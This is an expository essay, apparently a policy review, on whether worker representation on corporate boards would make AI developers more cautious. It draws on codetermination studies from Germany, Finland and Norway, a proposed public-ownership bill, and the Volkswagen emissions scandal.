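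Many employees might favour rapid development even if they owned no equity. People who think nobody should build very powerful AI are unlikely to apply to companies trying to build it. The Collective Intelligence Project describes staff at these companies as people with strong convictions who want to transform the world through technology. The Brookings commentary says some developers are tempted to hire only "true believers".

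Resignations could make the electorate less cautious. The investor notes that some employees have resigned because they felt they had too little influence over their company's direction, and that others will replace them. When an employee leaves over safety, the electorate loses a vote for caution. Some of those who leave start another developer, as former OpenAI employees did with Anthropic. The investor welcomes these start-ups because they show that other approaches are possible, but they also add competitors to the race.

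Employees who favour caution in general may still oppose it at their own company because they fear a less careful rival will overtake them. The investor anticipates this worry and argues that companies that share power well with their workforce can build faster. That might persuade an ambitious engineer to support a works council, but it is an argument against the proposal for anyone who wants staff representation to slow risky development.

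Staff would have no mandate from the public, even if they held no shares and had no special enthusiasm for AI. A few thousand well-paid people in one industry would be voting on risks that fall on everyone else. The Collective Intelligence Project thinks employees represent broader interests than executives and major shareholders do, but also that some decisions affect too much of society to leave to a small group of employees or experts.

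The International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work sees a similar danger in companies generally. It wants staff directors to work closely with national unions so that the directors consider more than their own company's interests. That safeguard would be hard to reproduce at American AI developers, where unions have little presence.

### Should the public hold the seats instead?

The Collective Intelligence Project suggests a rotating council of experts and members of the public that could hold a seat on an AI company's board. The council could also work under a contract with the company, like the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions. The company could choose whether to make the council's decisions binding. Separate juries of experts would review a model's test results and judge how serious its social effects were.

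Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would give the public half of each large AI company. He said that the public must be able to slow AI down. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, explains in *An End to AI Competition?* that an AI company with more than $200 million in gross receipts would have to issue as many new shares as it already has and give them to the government. This would halve the percentage owned by every existing shareholder, including staff.

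A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and name directors to each company's board. In a New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders described the board seats as equal representation for the government. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Sanders.

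The commission's directors would have to pursue public goals, including safety and worker welfare, even when that hurt the company financially, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Other directors who voted with them for those goals would have the same protection. Staff directors would owe their loyalty to the company, so a commission director would have a much clearer duty than they would to oppose releasing a profitable but dangerous model.

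But public ownership would create its own conflict of interest. Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay out 5% a year, or more than $1,000 for every American. Once people relied on those payments, the commission would face pressure to keep AI companies valuable. Voters might have less to lose than an engineer with millions in shares, but they would still have a financial interest in AI's growth.

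American Action Forum expects the commission's directors to serve political goals, and other directors to change their votes for fear of government retaliation. It also objects that directors with the same instructions would sit on competing companies' boards, which could lead those companies to coordinate. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating how the companies compete, but the think tank doubts anyone could enforce the ban.

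Someone who fears a race between AI developers might see an advantage in having the commission's directors on every board. A staff director at one company can slow only that company, and her colleagues may oppose her because its rivals won't slow down. If the commission's directors applied the same safety standard everywhere, no company would fall behind the others by meeting it. It is unclear whether the bill's ban would allow this.

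The bill has little prospect of passing soon. The Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the day Sanders introduced it, and he was still its only sponsor when BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed it in August. More modest kinds of public ownership have attracted wider interest. President Trump has spoken favourably of government stakes in AI companies, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI. A stake of that size could raise a lot of money but would give the public little control without special voting rights.

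### Three predictions about staff votes

The first prediction is that staff directors would oppose or delay risky releases more often than other directors, even when the delay reduced the value of their own shares. In other industries, companies with staff directors should also take fewer risks and do less harm to outsiders. Evidence on harm to outsiders would matter more than evidence on financial caution, because employees can want a financially stable company simply to protect their jobs.

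If staff votes instead sped up AI development, staff directors would support faster growth and resist pauses. The revolt at OpenAI fits this prediction. Fortune reports that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats after Altman returned. But the employees were defending a chief executive, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would vote on a particular model. Evidence that employees become more willing to take risks as their shares grow more valuable would support the prediction more directly.

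Staff votes might also change little. Staff directors could lose every contested vote, or they could rarely disagree with the executives. AI researchers with scarce skills might already get most of what they want without a vote. If staff votes do change little, similar companies with and without staff directors should make much the same decisions, which can be checked in Germany and other countries with codetermination.

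Each prediction could be right about a different kind of decision. The same employees might oppose a military contract, welcome an early product release and take no interest in how the company finances its data centres. Evidence that staff directors change pay or investment is therefore not enough to predict how they would vote on a dangerous model.

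## Do worker seats change pay, investment and strategy?

A long-standing objection to codetermination is that it makes owners invest less. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1979 that workers with control rights would use them to take more of a company's returns. Owners would expect this and put their money elsewhere, leaving the country with less capital, fewer jobs and lower pay. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it is worst for spending that owners cannot recover.

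Suppose an owner can buy a machine for $100. It would produce $120 of output, and she could resell it for $40. If her workers have no bargaining power, she makes $20. If they do have bargaining power, then once she owns the machine, they can bargain with her over the $80 difference between its output and its resale value. If they can claim a quarter of that, they get $20 and she makes nothing. If they can claim a third, she would lose money, so she won't buy the machine.

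If an investment costs *c*, has a resale value of *r*, and workers can claim a share *s* of the surplus, it must produce at least *c* + (*c* − *r*) × *s*/(1 − *s*) to be worth making. For example, if workers can claim a third of the surplus, a machine that costs $100 and can be resold for $40 must produce at least $130. If it had no resale value, it would have to produce at least $150.

Jensen and Meckling meant this as a criticism, but someone who wants AI developers to slow down might see it as an advantage. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing time, which nobody can resell afterwards. If the hold-up argument is right, staff directors could slow an AI developer by making investors more reluctant to fund it, whatever the directors thought about safety.

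### The reform of August 1994

Companies with worker directors tend to differ from other companies in many ways, so a simple comparison cannot isolate the effect of those board seats. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) used a change in German law that treated similar companies differently depending on when they were founded.

From 1952, German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board, even if they had fewer than 500 employees. Among these small corporations, only those wholly owned by a single family were exempt. In 1994 the government proposed ending the requirement for all small stock corporations, to match the rules for limited liability companies. The Social Democrats, who had a majority in the upper house, wanted to keep it. In late May the two sides agreed that existing corporations would keep their employee representatives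 permanently, while those registered from 10 August 1994 would have none unless they grew past 500 employees.

Jäger and colleagues compared corporations founded in the two years before that date with those founded in the two years after. Parliament passed the compromise within weeks, so founders had little time to plan around it, and the researchers found no sign that any had delayed registering. The mix of industries did not differ significantly between the two groups, and about half the companies in each still existed after 20 years. Among listed companies with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29.9% of board seats in the older group and 3.0% in the newer one, so the law had changed who sat on boards.

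A company founded in 1993 might pay more than one founded in 1995 simply because it is older. To check for this, the researchers made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. The reform could not have caused any gap between the older and younger ones, so the researchers subtracted that gap from the one they had found among stock corporations. The pay results barely changed.

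| Outcome | Estimated difference in companies with staff directors | Does the margin of error include zero? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay, adjusted for who works there | 0.4% to 2.3% higher | Yes |
| Employees' share of the value the company adds | About 3 percentage points lower | Yes |
| Value added per worker | 2% to 8% higher | Yes |
| Fixed assets | About 54% to 73% higher | Yes |
| Fixed assets per worker | About 56% to 80% higher | Not in the estimates that compare companies within the same industry |

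In the simple comparison between older and younger corporations, the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 4% in adjusted pay. By comparison, studies typically find that American union members earn 10% to 20% more than other workers. Worker directors also did not narrow the pay gap between the best- and worst-paid employees. In both groups of corporations, a company with 10% more value added per worker paid about 0.7% more, so employees with seats on the board did not seem to capture a larger share of the company's success.

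Some of the older companies had no staff directors because one family owned them, and some of the newer ones had them because they had grown large or belonged to a large corporate group. This overlap makes the estimates slightly smaller than the effect of having staff directors, but it involves too few companies to hide a big increase in pay.

### How much more did these companies invest?

The study is widely known for its result on investment. *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reported that companies with staff directors had capital stocks 40% to 50% larger than those without. That would be a remarkably large effect from giving workers a third of the seats on a board that meets a few times a year.

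The summary describes the first version of the paper, from November 2019, which focused on capital. By August 2020 the paper focused mainly on pay and used official wage records, which could be matched to financial data for fewer companies over a shorter period. The capital estimates remained large. The first version had also found that companies with staff directors outsourced less and that a larger share of their income went to capital, but both of those estimates were closer to zero in the smaller sample.

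The capital estimates are also very imprecise. For the lowest estimate of total fixed assets, the 95% confidence interval runs from a capital stock about a fifth smaller to one about three times as large. The per-worker estimates are more precise, and some are statistically significant. The researchers tested ten measures of size, output and capital, so one or two could be significant by chance, but all their main estimates for capital are positive. The study is therefore good evidence against a large fall in investment, but weak evidence for a rise of any particular size.

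Staff directors may favour investment because they expect to work at the company longer than shareholders expect to hold its shares. Jäger and colleagues quote Berthold Huber, a worker representative on the board of Siemens, who said codetermination was about protecting the company long-term through investment and innovation. In local negotiations, German workers often ask for guaranteed investment in their own plant, which makes the plant harder to close.

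The hold-up argument also assumes that workers bargain only over pay. If they can also bargain over investment, they can insist that the company invest in the machine and then share what it produces. In a summary of the first version, Jäger and colleagues describe a model in which some worker influence corrects underinvestment, but too much leads the company to overinvest.

Overinvestment could suit both executives, who may enjoy running a bigger company, and employees, who may feel safer in one. Both might prefer a new building to a dividend. The researchers found no fall in profits, but without data on dividends or the companies' value, they could not tell whether shareholders gained or lost from the extra capital.

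### Evidence from Finland and Norway

In 1991 Finland gave employees of companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation on the board or on an advisory council. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compares how companies above and below that size changed after the law took effect. Labour productivity rose in the companies the law covered. Employees were no less likely to resign, which suggests their jobs had not become much more attractive. An online summary of the paper describes the gains in productivity, company survival and capital per worker as slight.

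The Finnish law aimed mainly to improve communication between managers and staff, and an advisory council has no vote on the board. The higher productivity may therefore have come from better information rather than from any employee power to block decisions.

Jäger and Schoefer worked on both the German and the Finnish studies, so a Norwegian study by a different team is a useful check. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) used official records on about 1.5 million workers and 128,000 companies from 2004 to 2014.

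Workers who moved from a company without staff directors to one with them gained 4% in pay, compared with former colleagues who moved to another company without them. Workers who moved the other way lost 3%. Pay was also steadier in companies with staff directors. When a company's value added fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.2% if it had staff directors and by 0.9% if it did not.

The researchers concluded that worker seats did not cause these advantages. Norwegian companies with staff directors are larger and more unionised, and larger, more unionised companies pay more and protect wages better anyway. Once the researchers accounted for size and union membership, the advantages disappeared.

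Two further tests support this conclusion. Norwegian employees gain a right to board seats when their company reaches a certain size. At that size, the share of companies with staff directors jumps, but wages do not. When companies first adopted staff directors, their wages also did not change significantly compared with wages at companies that adopted them later. Few if any measures of company performance changed either.

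Norway's result is particularly relevant to the United States because companies in both countries have a single board. Norwegian staff directors are likely to be closer to daily business than members of a German supervisory board, but they made no measurable difference to pay.

### What happens to the share price?

Older research on German companies gives shareholders more reason to worry. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004) studied large listed companies around the threshold of 2,000 employees and found that those with parity codetermination traded at a discount of almost a third to those with one-third codetermination. But Blandhol and colleagues report that Gorton and Schmid found no significant difference in average wages, so higher pay does not explain the discount.

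Larry Fauver and Michael Fuerst (2006) were more favourable, finding that a moderate amount of employee representation could raise a company's market value, especially in industries where different parts of the company have to coordinate closely. AI development probably fits that description, because researchers, engineers and data centre staff depend on one another.

A company can cross the 2,000-employee threshold by hiring or dismissing people. The decisions that researchers want to explain therefore also affect which group a company falls into, a problem that the 1994 study avoids. The threshold also separates companies whose employees have half the board seats from those whose employees have a third, so comparisons around it reveal little about the effect of having no staff directors.

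Gorton and Schmid's discount does not directly contradict the 1994 study. Jäger and colleagues mostly studied small, unlisted companies with weaker representation, and they could not observe share prices. Shareholders might lose when workers hold half the seats but be largely unaffected when workers hold a third. Shareholders might also mark down a company that spends its cash on buildings, even if its reported profits stay the same. The size of the workers' share matters for AI developers because Warren's and Sanders's plans would reserve at least 40% and 45% of board seats for staff, more than the third in the 1994 study but less than the half at the German companies that traded at a discount.

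### Why are the effects so small?

In almost every country with staff directors, shareholders' representatives can outvote them by voting together. Shareholders' representatives usually have more seats, and on a German parity board they have the chair's casting vote. A French staff director quoted in EPI's review by Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy said he had not managed to overturn a single vote since his election in 1999.

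German evidence hints that equal votes might have a larger effect. Jan Svejnar (1981) found that average wages rose by about 6% in the industries covered by the 1951 coal and steel law, under which shareholders have no casting vote. Felix FitzRoy and Kornelius Kraft (1993) found only small effects on labour costs from the 1976 law, which gives shareholders a casting vote. Svejnar used industry-wide average wages, so anything else that raised steelworkers' pay in those years could explain some of the difference. EPI's review finds little convincing evidence on strong forms of codetermination.

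Most boards with staff directors try to reach agreement, and contested votes are rare. Staff directors told interviewers that the shareholders' directors wanted their views. They could also have influence that doesn't appear in votes, since executives may drop plans they expect the staff side to resist. But if this happened often on important matters, it should eventually affect pay or profits, and the German and Norwegian researchers found no clear effect on either.

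Shareholders' control also affects how staff directors behave. Jäger and colleagues point out that shareholders can outvote anyone who makes extreme demands, so a staff director who wants to achieve something has a reason to be moderate and look for allies. Even a radical elected by employees might become a negotiator after a year or two.

Many staff directors hardly try to influence the board on strategy. Fewer than 5% of Finnish representatives said they had influence over strategy, production, outsourcing or investment, according to EPI. One complained that management had already decided by the time he heard about a plan. Swedish staff directors are almost silent when the board discusses strategy but very active on working conditions. More than 90% of Swedish directors say they have a large impact on working conditions. An Austrian representative thought running the company was management's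 job and did not want to interfere.

Pay is mostly outside the board's control too. In Germany, unions and employers' associations negotiate minimum rates for whole industries, and individual companies can pay more. A supervisory board can discuss whether the company should take part in those negotiations, but it does not set ordinary employees' wages. Staff directors would therefore have to influence pay indirectly, for example by choosing more generous executives.

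Executives seem comfortable with staff directors. EPI's review cites surveys in which 71% of German executives opposed repealing the codetermination laws, and only 9% of Swedish directors thought staff directors had a negative effect on companies. These results are reassuring for a company worried that staff directors would hurt it, but they also give some reason to doubt that staff directors restrain executives.

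### Would the results hold at an AI developer?

Like AI developers, the companies in the 1994 study were fairly young, and most were private. But few had more than 500 employees, and they operated in a country where works councils and industry-wide wage agreements were common. In its review, EPI warns against assuming that European results would hold in the United States, where unions are much weaker. European staff directors often pass what they learn to union negotiators, but an AI developer's staff would usually have no union.

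Industry agreements do not seem to explain why pay stayed the same in Germany. Jäger and colleagues found no larger effect on pay in industries where fewer companies had such agreements. The effect looked slightly larger, at 3% to 4%, where works councils were common, but the margin of error included zero. If board seats work better alongside works councils, they might do even less for pay at an American company that has none.

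AI researchers hardly need a board seat to raise their pay. In the bargaining model that Jäger and colleagues use, a worker's wage equals what she could get elsewhere plus a share of the surplus she helps create. A rival's $5 million offer already gives a researcher most of her bargaining power, and a staff director would not change that offer. Investors in an AI developer already have to allow for demands like hers, so the hold-up problem exists there even without codetermination.

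Office and support staff have weaker offers from other employers, so they would have more to gain from a board that cared about their pay, and they would have many of the votes. EPI's review raises the possibility that directors elected by the whole workforce would narrow pay differences and drive the most talented people to companies without staff directors. Germany's staff directors did not narrow pay differences, but German companies were not competing for a few hundred very highly paid researchers.

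Investors might also react differently. According to NBER's summary, staff directors did not appear to make it harder for German companies to raise outside money, but those companies did not need the sums that AI developers do. The German companies also had staff directors because the law required them. If a company adopted them voluntarily, investors might think its workers had gained the upper hand, and its share price could fall. A law covering every large AI developer would not single out one company, which is an argument for legislation over a voluntary scheme.

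The finding that staff directors stay out of strategy may be the least likely to apply to AI developers. A Swedish factory worker may reasonably think that the finance director knows more than she does about an acquisition. A researcher on an AI developer's board would have less reason to defer to executives on a model's safety, and she could probably find another job if they resented her. She would be more likely to speak up than the staff directors in these studies, though a majority could still outvote her.

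Even if the German result on investment carried over, it would not mean that staff directors restrained the company. At an AI developer, more fixed capital would largely mean more data centres and chips, which would help it train more powerful models sooner. Researchers who need computing power for their own projects would have good reason to vote for this investment. Spending on safety work goes largely to salaries and computing time, which would not ordinarily count as fixed assets. Hiring 50 people to test models for dangerous abilities, for example, would barely change a developer's fixed assets.

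## Do worker seats reduce a company's financial risk?

A company can invest more and still take less risk, for instance by expanding a profitable factory instead of buying a struggling rival. Staff directors are likely to prefer the expansion, because employees have a lot to lose if their company fails and little to gain if it does extremely well.

### Why employees should dislike risk

Suppose a company owes its bank $80 million. If it changes nothing, it will be worth $100 million, so it can repay the bank and leave its shareholders $20 million. It could instead bet everything on a new product, with an even chance of ending up worth $160 million or $20 million.

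The bet lowers the company's average value to $90 million but raises the average value of the shareholders' stake to $40 million, twice what it would be otherwise. The shareholders would have $80 million if the bet succeeded and nothing if it failed. The bank would have only an even chance of getting all its money back, and the employees would have an even chance of losing their jobs.

Lin, Schmid and Xuan (2016), in *Employee Representation and Financial Leverage*, expect employees and banks to want similar things because both have fixed claims on the company. Banks collect interest and repayments, employees collect wages and later a pension, and neither group gets more if the company takes a risk that succeeds. Most employees also depend on one job, whereas shareholders can spread their money across dozens of companies.

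Losing a job often means lower pay in the next one, because much of what employees learn about their company's procedures, equipment and culture is worth little elsewhere. Bigus, Grahn and Kieslich, in *Codetermination and CEO compensation*, cite research in which German employees earned up to 13.5% less in the year after losing a job. In the United States, employees still earned up to 12% less six years later.

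Some employees have less reason to be cautious. Someone two years from retirement may not care much whether the company survives the next decade. Lin and colleagues also point out that state insurance protects German workers comparatively well when their employer becomes insolvent.

### Do staff directors protect jobs in a slump?

Employees could accept slightly lower wages in return for a promise that they won't be laid off in bad years. Shareholders can bear the risk of a bad year more easily because they own shares in other companies. But employers rarely put such a promise in writing, and in a slump they can save money by breaking it. *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (Kim, Maug and Schneider, 2018) suggests that staff directors can make the company keep the promise.

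The study covered the workplaces of 142 large listed German companies between 1990 and 2008. It counted an industry as being in a slump if companies outside the sample had cut the industry's workforce by at least 5% and did not reverse the cut the following year. Using outside companies meant that the sample companies' own layoffs could not create the slump.

During slumps, workplaces in companies with parity codetermination kept about 8% more of their staff than workplaces in other companies, most of which had one-third codetermination. Employment at the parity companies did not fall significantly.

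Only skilled manual workers and white-collar staff had this protection. Unskilled manual workers at parity companies still lost their jobs. Kim and colleagues looked up the occupations of staff directors in 1990, 1999 and 2008 and found no unskilled manual workers among them. They conclude that the protection works only for employees who have people like themselves on the board.

Wages were about 3.3% lower at parity companies, which fits the idea that employees give up some pay for job security. The estimated gap was about as large for the least qualified employees, who may therefore have given up pay for protection they did not get, although the margin of error for that estimate included zero. Kim and colleagues cannot completely rule out that employees accepted lower wages for some other benefit, such as better working conditions.

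By contrast, Jäger and colleagues found no effect on pay when employees had a third of the seats. Both results could be right. If a third of the seats is too few to enforce a promise about jobs, employees have no reason to accept lower wages in return for it. The companies were also very different. Jäger and colleagues mostly studied small, young ones, while those in the other study were 85 years old on average.

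Parity companies are larger than the rest, so Kim and colleagues checked whether size could explain their results. They repeated the analysis with false cut-offs between 1,500 and 2,500 employees, and the effect on jobs was strongest around the real cut-off of 2,000.

They also compared companies just above and just below 2,000 employees, which is a stronger test because such companies should be much alike apart from their boards. It supported the results on both jobs and wages, although the effect on jobs was no longer significant when they used only the companies closest to the threshold. The wage gap in this test was about 8%, but they did not adjust for other differences between the companies, so the evidence that parity lowers wages is better than the evidence for any exact figure.

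### Who pays for safer jobs?

A company that keeps its staff in a slump has higher fixed costs, meaning costs that do not fall when sales do. For example, a company with $100 million in revenue, $60 million in wages and $30 million in materials makes a profit of $10 million. If its revenue falls by 10% and it cuts wages and materials by the same proportion, its profit falls to $9 million. If it can cut only materials, its profit falls to $3 million.

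Operating leverage is the sensitivity of a company's profits to its sales. Udoieva-Wagner and Rapp (2025), in *Board-Level Employee Representation and Risk Sharing Between Shareholders and Employees*, used the 1976 Act as a natural experiment to test whether staff directors increase it. They found that companies' labour costs became less responsive to revenue, specifically in industries with high staff turnover, and that operating leverage rose. Because parliament imposed the change, this is fairly good evidence of cause and effect.

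Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in their later data. When a slump hit all of a company's workplaces, annual profit as a share of total assets fell by 3 percentage points at companies without parity and by 3.6 points more at companies with it. The stock market value of parity companies also fell further. When an industry was growing, parity companies added staff only about half as fast as the others, perhaps because it would be hard to lay people off later.

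Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in profits or market value over good and bad years together. The saving on wages seems to have roughly compensated shareholders for the extra risk. Gorton and Schmid's discount of almost a third suggests that shareholders do much worse, but in a survey cited by Kim and colleagues, two of the four studies of market value found a negative effect and two found no effect.

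Staff directors therefore seem to have moved risk from skilled employees to shareholders. This benefits the employees, but it does not mean the company as a whole took fewer risks.

### Why would cautious employees accept more debt?

In two separate comparisons, Lin and colleagues found that parity companies had more debt, although one might expect cautious staff directors to oppose borrowing. Debt makes a company more likely to fail because the company has to pay interest even in bad years.

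| | Around the threshold | Around the 1976 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 103 companies with 1,500 to 2,500 employees in Germany | 203 listed companies |
| Years | 2005 to 2013 | 1972 to 1983 |
| Comparison | Companies just above 2,000 employees with those just below | Companies that had to adopt parity with companies of similar size that did not |
| Debt as a share of debt plus equity | Just over 10 percentage points higher with parity | About 5 percentage points higher with parity |

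Both designs are fairly strong. Debt did not jump at 1,000, 1,500, 2,500 or 3,000 employees, where the law on parity does not change. In the older data, debt followed a similar path in both groups of companies before the Act. Owners who disliked parity could have biased the comparison by keeping their companies just below 2,000 employees, but neither Lin and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues found an unusual number of companies there.

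One possible explanation is that executives borrow to strengthen their bargaining position against employees. A company that owes most of its spare cash to a bank can tell its staff that it has none left for a pay rise. Lin and colleagues prefer the explanation that banks lend more, and on better terms, to companies whose staff directors discourage risky plans. Similarly, a bank may lend more to a civil servant than to an actor with the same average income, because the civil servant's income is steadier.

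Lin and colleagues examined 253 loans to 61 companies and found that parity companies paid about 1.5 percentage points less in interest above the benchmark rate, had longer to repay and had fewer conditions to meet. This supports the banking explanation, since lenders would be unlikely to offer better terms to a company that had borrowed too much as a bargaining tactic. But the finding is only a correlation, because the loans went to companies of all sizes, not just those near the threshold.

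Companies partly owned by banks provide a better test. A bank that owns shares can influence executives directly, so it has less need for staff directors to do so. Near the threshold, parity made no difference to debt at these companies. A tax reform announced in late 1999 then encouraged German banks to sell their shares. Among 62 companies that banks had partly owned, those without parity reduced their debt after the reform, while those with parity had no significant reduction. The sample is small, but the reform was unrelated to codetermination, so it is unlikely to have caused this difference by itself.

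Lin and colleagues also found signs that parity companies took fewer business risks. Near the threshold, parity companies made fewer acquisitions, and the stock market reacted better to the ones they announced. Their cash flow and profits also varied less from year to year. If those results are right, staff directors could accept more debt without endangering more jobs, because a company with steadier income can carry more debt.

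The steadier profits are hard to reconcile with the deeper losses that Kim and colleagues found. A company that avoids acquisitions might have smoother profits in most years and still lose more when its whole industry shrinks. The companies also differed in size. Lin and colleagues studied medium-sized ones near the threshold, and Kim and colleagues studied mainly much larger ones. But Udoieva-Wagner and Rapp's finding of higher operating leverage is another reason to doubt that parity makes profits steadier in general. In an early study, Benelli, Loderer and Lys (1987) found signs of lower risk-taking but described them as "very weak and rarely statistically significant".

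The evidence that parity protects skilled employees' jobs is stronger than the evidence that it makes the whole company safer. When a company is close to insolvency, its bank may want to sell the assets to recover its money, while employees want the company to stay open. Employees might then favor a gamble they would normally oppose, because it might save the company.

### Pensions and executives' bonuses

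Company pensions are a more direct test of employees' caution, because employees bear some of the loss if a plan fails. In *Employee Representation and the Risk of Corporate Pension Plans*, Heusel uses Germany's legal requirements for staff directors and finds that parity companies take less risk in both funding their pension plans and investing the money. The theory predicts this result, but employees expect to receive this money themselves, so the finding is weaker evidence of how staff directors would treat a risk that falls on someone else.

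Staff directors can also influence risk through executives' pay. Suppose a chief executive has an option to buy a share for $100. If the share is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110, the option is worth $5 on average. If the share is equally likely to be worth $50 or $150, the option is worth $25 on average, although the average share price is the same. Options therefore reward executives for taking risks, so cautious staff directors should oppose them and prefer deferred bonuses, which executives receive only if the company does well over several years.

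Bigus and colleagues tested this on 111 listed German companies between 2015 and 2022. They scored each company on employees' share of the supervisory board and of the committee that handles pay, and on whether the deputy chair was a staff director.

Companies with higher scores were more likely to pay deferred bonuses, and this result held in most of the researchers' checks. But 91% of chief executives had such bonuses, so the result depends on the 9% who did not. The typical performance period was only three years, and about 60% of the bonuses depended mainly on the share price. An executive could therefore earn one by taking a risk that succeeded within three years but harmed the company afterwards.

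The results on other kinds of pay are weaker. At companies with more codetermination, a slightly larger share of the chief executive's pay depended on performance. Going from no staff directors to a third of the seats on both the board and the pay committee was associated with an increase of about 1.7 percentage points in that share. Staff directors may accept that performance pay encourages some risk-taking because they want executives to work harder for the company's success.

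In the main analysis, companies with more codetermination were not significantly less likely to grant stock options. Some other measures showed a link, but it disappeared when the researchers accounted for dependence between observations from the same company. Only about 11% of chief executives had options, so staff directors had few plans to oppose.

All the results on executive pay are correlations. Large companies have more staff directors and also pay their executives differently. Bigus and colleagues adjusted for size and tried to isolate the effect of codetermination by using the number of employees and whether the company was an SE. But both could affect executive pay in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge they did not prove causation.

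### Would AI staff be as cautious?

These studies measure risks to a company's income and its employees' jobs, not the risk of harm to people outside the company. An AI developer could release a dangerous model without ever having to lay anyone off. Its staff directors could even support the release to protect jobs, if they thought a delay would let a rival take the company's customers.

German employees are also cautious because they have little to gain from a gamble. In the earlier example, an engineer who owned 1% of the company would have $200,000 if it carried on as it was and an average of $400,000 if it took the bet. She might well accept an even chance of having to find a new job in return for the extra money. Many AI staff own shares, so their interests may be closer to those of the shareholders in that example than to those of the other employees.

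Job protection is also worth more to people who expect to stay. An employee earning $100,000 who accepts 3.3% less pay in exchange for job protection gives up $3,300 a year, and benefits only if she is still at the company when a slump comes. An engineer who plans to leave after two years has little reason to make that trade, or to worry about whether the company will be financially sound in ten years.

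Bigus and colleagues conclude that codetermination is less desirable, and possibly harmful, where employees have few company-specific skills. AI researchers learn their employer's code and methods, but rivals will pay a great deal for their general skill at training models.

Those rival offers matter because employees with few other job options have the most to fear from a layoff. Kim and colleagues found that parity's effect on jobs was about 5 percentage points larger where a few employers dominated an industry locally, though this result was only marginally significant. AI researchers in San Francisco are in nearly the opposite position, since many employers compete for them. A researcher who could find another job within a week might still oppose a reckless plan, but probably not out of fear of losing her job.

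An AI developer's office and support staff have weaker outside offers than its researchers, so they are more like the German employees in these studies. If they elected some of the staff directors, those directors might be more careful with the company's money than researchers would be. Contract workers who label data could face the same problem as Germany's unskilled workers, since they would probably have nobody on the board to protect their jobs.

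Nearly all the companies that Lin and colleagues studied also had works councils, as did most of the workplaces in Kim and colleagues' sample. The results therefore show what board seats add when employees already have other ways to resist layoffs. Worker directors at an American AI developer would not have the support of a works council, and American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason.

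## Do worker seats protect people outside the company?

The employees and banks that seem to benefit from staff directors have contracts with the company, but the people an AI model harms often don't. A cyberattack or a catastrophe would mainly harm people who had never worked for the developer, while its employees might already have earned bonuses and promotions from the model.

Gelter (2016), in *Employee Participation in Corporate Governance and Corporate Social Responsibility*, thinks codetermination clearly improves how a company treats its own employees but sees no reason to expect it to improve the company's effects on everyone else. If a factory cuts its costs by polluting, the savings can support wages and careers as well as dividends. He allows that directors chosen by employees might share the public's values more than directors chosen by profit-seeking investors do, but he treats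 this as speculation.

Suppose cheating on a pollution test would add $10,000 to an employee's earnings, but she would lose $100,000 if the cheating came to light. If the chance of exposure is 5%, her expected loss is $5,000, so she does better if the company cheats. At 20%, her expected loss rises to $20,000, and she should want the company to be honest. In general, she can expect to gain from a harmful decision whenever her gain is greater than her loss if exposed multiplied by the chance of exposure. This calculation leaves out the harm to other people, which affects her choice only if she shares in it or cares about the victims.

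The Allies hoped that worker seats would keep German industry from arming for another war, but Gelter points out that no occasion ever arose to test this. The best-known test of whether worker directors protect people outside the company concerns air pollution.

### The Volkswagen emissions scandal

Between 2007 and 2015, Volkswagen fitted at least 11 million vehicles with a "defeat device", software that made diesel engines run cleanly during official tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

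Few large companies have given their employees more power than Volkswagen. *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2016), by Charles Elson, Craig Ferrere and Nicholas Goossen on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that employees and their unions filled ten of the 20 seats on the supervisory board. The Porsche and Piëch families, with 50.7% of the shareholders' votes, controlled five more. The state of Lower Saxony, where Volkswagen has its headquarters, had 20% of the votes and appointed two directors. It still has that right, according to Volkswagen's *Corporate Governance*.

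Volkswagen is the region's largest employer, so Lower Saxony's politicians had good reason to side with the staff directors on jobs. Together the two groups had 12 of the board's 20 votes. On most parity boards, the shareholders' directors can win any vote by staying united, but at Volkswagen they were unlikely to stay united against the workforce.

In 2015, Volkswagen's chairman, Ferdinand Piëch, tried to remove the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. Stephan Weil, the premier of Lower Saxony, backed Winterkorn, as did Bernd Osterloh, the head of the works council, and Piëch's cousin Wolfgang Porsche. Piëch had to resign instead. *Mandatory Worker Representation on the Board and Its Effect on Shareholder Wealth* (Petry, 2018) quotes his remark in 2006 that he had never known anyone at a German corporation who could "survive with 10 votes of the labor side against him".

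Until then, Piëch and the staff side had mostly wanted the same thing. He wanted to build the world's largest carmaker, which would need many workers. Gulf News' *A scandal rooted in a moribund corporate culture* reports that job losses were almost taboo, even at the notoriously inefficient main factory in Wolfsburg. Critics suspected that Piëch preserved jobs in exchange for the staff directors' support for his other plans. A works council spokesman left to work in Piëch's personal office and later returned to the council as its general manager.

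### What did the directors know?

Piëch claimed that some directors had an early warning. IndustryWeek's *VW Denies Ex-Chairman's Accusations in Diesel Cheating Scandal* cites a report in the newspaper *Bild* that he told prosecutors he had learned of possible cheating in February 2015. He said he had informed Winterkorn and then four directors: Weil, Porsche, Osterloh and Berthold Huber, a former head of IG Metall.

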